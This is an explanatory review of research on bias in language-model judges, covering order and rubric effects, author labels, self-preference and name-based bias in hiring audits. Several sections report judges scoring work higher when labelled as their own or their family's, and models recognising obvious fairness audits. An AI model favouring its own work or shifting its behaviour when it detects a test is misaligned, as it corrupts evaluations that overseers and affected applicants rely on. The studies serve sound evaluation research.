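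Zarei and colleagues got more consistent verdicts by having the judge first write an assessment of each summary on its own, then compare the two on four separate criteria, with ties allowed. Disagreement between the orders fell by 44 to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without the assessments or the tie option. But much of this consistency came from ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons.

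### Repeatable judges can be biased

Some flips in a swap test occur only because a judge can change its verdict when the same request is repeated, so the test needs the same kind of baseline as a test of option letters. Zarei and colleagues sent the judges identical requests in three separate runs, using 50 of the articles. Each request put the article last and required a forced choice. The difference between the two columns estimates the effect of order.

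| Judge | Verdicts that differ, same order twice | Verdicts that differ, order swapped (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% |

Order accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's flips, but noise could explain more than half of gpt-oss-120b's. The two noisier judges are reasoning models. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges for *Judging the Judges*. They also found that judges usually give the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, so random variation cannot explain position bias.

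Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how unstable verdicts are over many more repetitions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. The instability was concentrated in certain tasks. Each judge had eight tasks on which more than 20% of its verdicts were in the minority, and at least eight on which all its verdicts agreed. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

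These figures combine repeat noise with any order effect, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers for each trial. They also use a different measure from the table above. If 14% of verdicts are in the minority, two single verdicts will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Repeating a request without changing the order of the texts cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first text gives the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 21 judges from nine providers, using MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts had compared. Two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability but had the strongest position bias of the 21.

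Norman and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of texts in both orders, and measured position bias as how far the win rate of the text in position A was from 50%. The bias was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had predicted less than 5 points for three newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, at 3.8.

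A low score on this measure does not mean that a judge rarely flips. In a forced choice, a pair with a consistent winner adds one vote for each position, while a pair that flips adds two votes for the same one. The lean towards the first position is therefore

lean = (share of pairs where the first text wins twice − share where the second text wins twice) / 2.

When the article came last, gpt-oss-120b chose whichever summary was shown first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever was shown second on 12.3%. Its verdict therefore flipped on almost 24% of pairs, but the flips nearly cancelled out, leaving a lean of only half a point. A large lean does imply many flips. In a forced choice, a lean of 19 points requires flips on at least 38% of pairs.

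### Why close comparisons flip more

Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the texts and much less on their difference in length. The smaller the quality gap, the more often the order determines the verdict. Zheng and colleagues' product model for option letters predicts the same pattern.

Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark in which the judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story. At its April launch, the median model changed its choice when the order was swapped in 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%, which is more than random choice would produce. On MT-Bench, where the answers differ more, Norman and colleagues measured a lean of 8 points for the same model. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that order bias is stronger when the texts are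 similar.

The summary judges complicate this a little. The pairs on which they flipped were barely more similar in meaning than the pairs on which they stayed consistent (0.876 versus 0.868, where 1 is the maximum). But nearly all the pairs were very similar, which left little room for a difference, and two summaries can be very similar even when one contains a serious mistake. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position whenever they have to choose and have little else to go on.

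Their results for separate criteria support this. With written assessments and ties allowed, the verdicts typically differed between the two orders in 43% of comparisons of informativeness and 4% of comparisons of fluency. The judges usually called fluency a tie in both orders. To compare informativeness, they had to work out which important facts each summary had left out. They named a winner more often on this criterion, even though the difference was hard to assess.

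This is awkward for leaderboards, where the models people most want to rank are often close in quality. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that in comparisons of job candidates, even the direction of the order effect depends on how good the candidates are.

### Scoring one text at a time

Position bias can also occur when a judge scores a single text, even though there is no second text to swap. The judge's instructions usually include a rubric, a list describing what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from this list is a multiple-choice question, so the judge can be biased by the position of the options.

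Six open models received each rubric in ten different orders, arranged so that every score from 1 to 5 appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B picked the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b instead picked the first more often, 27.8% of the time against 16.8% for the last, and gpt-oss-120b was close to even.

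Differences of this size can change which text ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts for each prompt, once using scores from the usual order and once using averages over the ten orders. The top-ranked text changed on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, since whole-number scores tie more often than averages do.

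When a judge scores several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, in one reply, the order of those qualities also affects the scores. For most judges, moving a quality from its best position in the list to its worst changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The largest change was 0.8 points.

The symbols used for scores also affect the verdict. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a 1-to-5 rubric and changed one feature at a time. They listed the scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. The table gives the share of 2,780 answers whose score changed.

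| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o's scores changed under the 5-to-1 list, they moved by an average of 1.2 points. The correlation between its scores and human ratings rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. The list therefore affects individual scores much more than the judge's overall performance. Li, Dou and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0 but did not measure how often a score changes when the same request is sent again, so some of the changes counted in each percentage would probably have occurred anyway.

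Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included that baseline when they tested the effect of reversing a scoring scale. They reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent text a 5 on the first scale and a 1 on the second, so its scores should match once the second is subtracted from 6. The number works like an option's name in a typed decision model, and the description works like the option's definition.

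Reversing the scoring scale changed some of the seven judges' scores, even allowing for noise. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the ordinary scale and 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 17 points. GPT-5.4 gave the same score 81.9% of the time after the reversal, but only 86.2% of the time when it repeated the ordinary scale, a drop of 4 points. Without the repeated runs as a baseline, the two judges would have looked about equally sensitive to the scale's direction.

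The loss ranged from zero to 33 points across five datasets and was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. The largest loss came from Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale, where exact matches are harder to get. Larger models did not reliably lose less. For example, the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters lost more than the one with 27 billion on four of the five datasets.

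## Does the author named on a text change its score?

An AI judge can score the same text differently when only the author's name changes. In current models the change is small on average, about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but it can exceed 0.7 points on a single text. The effect is much larger when a judge picks a winner instead of giving a score. Judges also rate work more highly when the prompt describes it as their own, whoever produced it.

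### One text, six filenames

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether a file's name affects how an AI judge scores the writing in it. The test used four documents Popov had written without AI help and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample answer to an exam question, and part of a book for general readers. Popov picked them because they were not very good, which left room for scores to rise.

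Three current models rated the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six filenames, a neutral "Document.md" and five that added "from" and a name (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model scored every pairing of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all. The table shows the average effect of the names, in points.

| Judge | AI name, compared with Sergey or no name | Own name, compared with the other two AI names | Chen, compared with Sergey |
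|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Two judges scored documents lower when they carried an AI's name, and the third scored them higher. Only Argon scored documents higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names.

The effects on single documents were often much larger.

| Document | Sonnet 5.5: Claude, compared with other AI names | Sonnet 5.5: other AI names, compared with no name | Argon: Chen, compared with Sergey |
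|---|---|---|---|
| Book extract | −0.56 | +0.52 | −0.35 |
| Chess overview | −0.49 | +0.77 | +0.01 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| Average | −0.10 | +0.28 | −0.05 |

Sonnet's own name, Claude, changed its scores by an average of −0.10 points. The name lowered the score by about half a point on two documents, made little difference on a third, and raised it by three quarters of a point on a fourth. Repeating the test more often on the same documents would make the average more precise but no more informative. An author who submits one text gets the effect for that text, which can be large even when the average is near zero. On the book extract, Sonnet's mean scores under the six filenames differed by up to 0.85 points, which is 44% of the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring documents.

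A single score would rarely reveal these effects, because the judge's scores for the same file vary. For a given document and filename, 95% of Sonnet's scores fell between 0.52 points below their mean and 0.72 above it. Three marks, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Sonnet's scores, so a label changes how often the judge gives one mark or another. On the exam answer, the name Claude raised Sonnet's mean from 3.56 to 4.25. The spread of the scores would fit a judge that nearly always gave 3.5 without the name and gave 4.5 about three quarters of the time with it. Texts that fall between two common marks may be the most sensitive to labels, much as close questions are the most sensitive to option letters. That could explain why the effect varies in size, but not why it varies in direction.

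The effect also depended on how the judge received the file. In the main experiment, the software put the filename and the document into the prompt as text. Popov then repeated the exam-answer test through a Claude agent that opened separate Sonnet sessions. When the agent pasted in the text, Sonnet's mean was 5.57 without a name and 5.58 with the name Claude. When the agent uploaded the file, the name lowered the mean from 4.77 to 4.49. This check covered only one model and one document, but the +0.69 effect from the main experiment did not carry over to either set-up.

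Four documents are too few to show how common such reversals are, so Popov ran a second study on 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. All three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, but the effect still varied by text. An effect shared by all texts accounted for 64% of the variation due to labels in Sol's scores and 63% in Argon's, but only 18% in Sonnet's.

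### "Your own" or "another language model"

When Claude is the judge and scores a text differently because it is labeled "Claude", it may be responding to Claude's reputation or to seeing its own name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by leaving out model names. They also removed writing style, which could reveal the true author.

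Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Each element was a ready-made sentence describing an event, character, setting or style, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, on four criteria and a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average advantage fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With all ten judges it was 0.18 points, but an analysis that let the effect differ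 between judges found no significant overall preference. The effect varied widely between judges, so some may still favour their own selections.

For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own selections with another model's, choosing pairs that the judge had scored about equally when it saw no labels. The judge then scored each selection separately under a true label and a false one. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the actual source. The table shows the average scores.

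| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label (across a row) changes the score by more than 0.4 points, while changing the true source (down a column) changes it by at most 0.02. On the separate criteria, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

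All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model". Compared with their blind scores, six judges both raised scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "your own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "another language model".

The researchers repeated the test on full research proposals after a separate model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not simply make judges more generous. Such labels can arise in ordinary use, for example when software has a model review its own draft, or when agents in a debate can see which arguments are their own.

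### Why votes move more than scores

An earlier study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), found far larger effects. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote short blog posts on ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with true names and with two sets of false names. Labels shifted the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points.

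Part of the reason is that voting magnifies small differences. Suppose a judge would score three posts 8.4, 8.3 and 8.1 out of 10, and a label takes 0.2 points off the first. That is only 2% of the scale, but the judge's vote goes to the second post instead. Saraf and colleagues also collected ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness, and the same labels moved those by at most 12 points out of 100.

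Even 12 points out of 100 equals 1.2 on a ten-point scale, well above Popov's averages. It is a maximum, however, so the fairer comparison is with the 0.77 that Popov found on a single document. The set-ups differed too. The blog posts came from the judges themselves, so each post's style could agree or clash with the name on it, whereas Popov's first four documents came from no model at all. And the real names evidently carried reputations, which Chae's anonymous labels could not. With Claude as judge, Claude's own posts received these shares of the vote:

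| Name shown on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |
| Gemini | 18% |

Claude's posts lost votes almost entirely when they were labelled as Gemini's. If Claude had simply favoured work labelled as its own, the name ChatGPT should have lowered their votes about as much. Gemini showed the same pattern as a judge, giving its own posts 11% of its votes under their true name and 51% under the name Claude. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten titles, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

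Votes also shifted considerably when labels identified the author only as a person or an AI. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 13 models and 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and the other from GPT-4. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 49% of the time without labels, 30% with true labels and 64% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore changed the models' rate by 34 points, compared with 14 for people.

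The even split without labels suggests that many pairs were close, although clear preferences in opposite directions could also produce it. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame does not explain the result. But models are not always more sensitive to labels than people are. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had both look for fallacies in arguments and found that source cues biased people more.

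### Do judges favour their own work without a label?

Many earlier studies reported that models prefer their own texts, a tendency called self-preference. A model may prefer its own text because it is better, so researchers began to look only at cases where the judging model's own answer was wrong or inferior. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and might pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

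One test of self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measures how much the judge's preference falls. On MMLU questions, the judge Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning against a correct one, only 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 36% and 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared with this substitution. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it.

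Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a preference that survived their controls for quality. They had four families of open models judge pairs of texts in both orders. No judge saw its own texts, only texts from its family. The obvious measure compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, but this mixes bias with quality. If *b* stands for how good a family's texts are and *γ* for the extra support from its own judge, that measure gives

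4/3 × (*b* + *γ*).

The factor 4/3 comes from having four families. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's texts removes *b* and leaves 4/3 × *γ*.

After the correction, Yi's judge looks as biased as Qwen's, because each gave its own family's texts 7.6 points more support than the other judges did on average. Yi's judge gave Yi's texts 49.7% support, compared with 42.1% from the other judges, and Qwen's judge gave Qwen's texts 62.0%, compared with 54.4%. Without the correction, Yi's judge looks neutral and only Qwen's seems to favour its own family. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adding human verdicts as a check on quality did not reduce the difference.

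Familiar wording may explain much of this lift. The judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to texts from their own family as to other texts, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This explanation would also fit the blind test by Chae and colleagues, where every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so no model's own wording was present. Chae and colleagues argue instead that familiarity cannot matter much, because each model made characteristic choices and its own selections should still have been the most familiar to it. But familiarity with a choice of story elements differs from familiarity with wording, which their test removed.

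Popov found that only some models prefer their own family's writing. Under a neutral filename, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than the texts' quality and the judge's strictness would predict, and Sol scored its own 0.34 higher. Sonnet scored its own 0.28 lower. Labelling a model's text with its own company's name instead of a rival's added at most 0.16 points. Much of the self-preference reported earlier was therefore a measurement artifact. Hiding the author's name removes the label's effect, but models that favour their own family's writing still do so.

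### When a name is fair evidence

An AI judge that responds to an author's name may be treating it as fair evidence of quality, and AI-written reviews sometimes include this reason. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers, each with an invented author from a high-ranked or low-ranked university. All nine favoured the high-ranked universities, and one review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign".

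Standard statistics shows how much weight a name deserves. A judge with an imperfect reading of a text should estimate its quality as

*w* × (quality according to the text) + (1 − *w*) × (average quality of that author's work),

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the reading. If two authors' names appear on the same text, the first term is identical, so the names should change the estimate by (1 − *w*) times the difference between the authors' averages. A judge with the whole text in front of it should have a high *w*. At *w* = 0.9, a gap of 0.75 points between two names would require authors whose work differs by 7.5 points on average.

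This defence clearly does not cover some label effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models agreed less with statements on social, political and health topics when the prompt attributed them to a Chinese person. Nationality is weak evidence of whether a particular statement is right, and a judge often should not use it, as with the race that an applicant's name may suggest.

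In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate their trust in answers to 150 health questions. The answers were labelled as human or AI work regardless of who wrote them. Every model gave the same answer a higher rating when it had the human label. But averaged over both labels, every model rated GPT-4o's answers higher than those by health professionals, so the human label favoured the group whose answers the models rated lower.

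The blog-post study by Saraf and colleagues does not rebut the defence, because it used real model names. Judges that raised scores for "Claude" and lowered them for "Gemini" may have relied on reputations, and they were not told that some names were false. Popov's test with filenames has the same weakness, although the judges only had to rate writing they could see in full. The reversals between documents are harder to defend, because a reputation should move every text's score in the same direction. Still, Claude might be better at exam answers than at popular books, and four documents are too few to rule that out.

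Chae and colleagues' design addresses this best. The label "another language model" carries no particular reputation, and the paired selections had received nearly equal blind scores. The label "your own" could still be evidence of quality if there were reason to expect a judge's own work to be better. But in the blind test, Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points below the others on average, and the smaller of the two Qwen models scored its own 0.90 points below. If the label had worked as evidence of quality, these two judges should have given lower scores to selections labeled "your own", but both gave them higher scores.

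Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, varied which model the judge was told it was. Without instructions about its identity, GPT-4o showed no preference between the names GPT and Gemini when pairing them with good and bad words. After a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT, and after an instruction that it was Gemini, over 99% favoured Gemini. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, which therefore had no record to judge by.

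The effect was smaller in more realistic tasks than in word pairing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised a particular model, or products built on one. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings when that model matched their assigned identity, but the difference was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

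## Do people's names change decisions about them?

People's names can change what a model decides about them, but in audits from 2026 the average gap between groups is usually about one percentage point or less. Prompts that resemble real hiring have produced gaps of up to 12 points. In models released since 2024, most gaps in hiring decisions favour Black and female applicants. Salary estimates, however, tend to favour men.

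### Testing employers with invented applicants

In a paired audit, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for one detail, usually the name. The method is adapted from economists' tests of employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Half had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

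Earlier researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors match exactly, and the actors knew what the study was about. Assigning names to paper résumés at random avoids both problems, so only the names can explain the gap in callbacks. A name is still an imperfect signal of race. Some employers may not notice the name, and it may also suggest social class. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose that name.

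For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants overall, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women did equally well on average.

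An employer might notice two identical résumés with different names, so field researchers also vary the rest of the application and compare averages. A model that receives each application in a separate request doesn't see the others, so researchers can send it copies that differ only in the name and check whether the name changed that particular decision.

### Fourteen models, one reversal

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on 14 models, using names from the two field experiments. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs and answered yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs that get two different answers affect the result. If *b* pairs favour the White-coded name and *c* favour the Black-coded one, out of *n* pairs in all, then

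gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Kline and colleagues measured almost exactly the same gap in employers. Because the model accepted 91% of applicants, this gap means it rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

The table shows seven of the models. Positive gaps favour White-coded or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

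| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
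| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black-coded names, two did so only before a correction for the number of models tested, and four showed no distinguishable gap between Black-coded and White-coded names. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, seven of them by less than a point.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 pushed models from copying the bias in their data to favouring minority names, and that more recent training is bringing them back to neutral. The first shift is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on a single 2023 model. The second fits OpenAI's models, whose gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but not GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, which had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

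Names can change many decisions even when the overall gap is small. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to a larger share of pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but its differences nearly cancelled out. Some of those differences may be random variation between repeated requests, a possibility Gao and colleagues exclude by assuming that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to the same request.

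### A second audit finds no clear gap

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

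The study used 12 applications in each of three fields and put 40 different names on each application. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, or ranked four at a time. In each field and format, the study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, for a total of 36 planned comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, no difference was distinguishable from zero, and the reversal did not appear. There was a hint of a gap in the hiring ratings, where applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092).

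A test too weak to detect a bias could also produce a result like this. To check, the researchers planted biases of known size in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. It estimated planted effects of 0.25 and 0.50 at 0.19 and 0.48, both clearly above zero. It estimated effects of 0.05 and 0.10 at 0.03 and 0.08, which were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The triage ranking test could therefore detect a moderate bias but might miss a small one. For hiring, a larger follow-up sample ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four.

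A scheduling flaw briefly made one part of the study seem to show a large bias. It paired Black names with weaker applications more often, so Black-named applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White-named ones under reworded instructions. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, rewording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

### List position can matter as much as the name

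In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any name group. The estimates are too uncertain to tell which effect is larger, but an employer who worried only about names would overlook an effect of at least similar size.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found much stronger order effects in the opposite direction. They gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four chose the better candidate more often when that résumé came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. With four résumés, the best candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last.

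### Models recognise an obvious audit

In some of Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the same application appeared four times, under names that signalled different races. The models gave all four the same rank every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models treat race fairly, or that they recognised a test of racial bias and behaved well.

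The researchers then showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the question was multiple choice, the models chose a test of fairness or demographic bias for 100% of these obvious audits. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of the audits that way.

Other rankings disguised the test by mixing the names with applications of varying quality. The models chose the fairness answer for 70% of these, but also for 74% of similar rankings that contained no contrast between groups. The multiple-choice question evidently suggested its own answer. Asked in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised rankings a fairness test, and none of the single applications. An audit that shows one applicant at a time, as Gao and colleagues' did, is therefore much less conspicuous than one that lists identical candidates side by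 side. (A model might still recognise a test without describing it as one.)

### Why the two audits differ

Sample size explains less of the difference than the totals suggest. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test, the acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600. They calculated that the test could reliably detect a gap of about half a point. The median gap among Gao and colleagues' later models was 0.6 points, so the test should have been just able to detect a typical gap.

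The second audit made many requests but used only 12 distinct applications in each field. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is near the cut-off, just as an option letter matters most on close questions. If few of the 12 were near the cut-off, the names had little chance to change the decision. Gao and colleagues covered thousands of jobs, and the names still changed the answer for only 2 to 15% of pairs.

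The question format matters for the same reason. A rating can show a shift too small to change a yes to a no. In the ratings, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested leaned slightly in the same direction as most of the later models Gao and colleagues tested.

Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both audits. It favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points in the first and rated them very slightly higher in the second, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. The first audit also included small models, and its largest gap came from the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no distinguishable gap. The two audits' results are compatible if some current models slightly favour Black-coded names and others do not.

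### Realistic hiring prompts

Neither audit gave the models much information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details can create a gap. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, their models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women, generally by a smaller margin.

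The effect was hard to predict. It disappeared in the commercial models when they had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference.

These results point in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' findings, but the gap is larger. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gao and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.37 points. The studies also used different résumés, but the contrast suggests that a realistic prompt can greatly enlarge a gap that is small with a simple one. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not rule this out. They also tested newer models than Karvonen and Marks did, and the newer models may respond differently.

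Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its stated reasoning. Deleting names would not be enough to prevent bias. When the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college alumni group, open models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

Their remedy changes the model's internal state instead of its instructions. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector *v*. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length 1 that tracks race inside the model. The product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far a vector lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit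 replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Afterwards ⟨*v*′, *u*⟩ equals *b* for every applicant, so this direction no longer distinguishes the groups. A second edit, along another direction, does the same for gender. With both edits applied at every layer, the gaps, including those that came from college membership, always fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Scores on the MMLU benchmark fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot apply it.

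### Salary estimates favour men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate a salary instead of making a hiring decision. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five mostly older models. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. Average estimates were 0.98 to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

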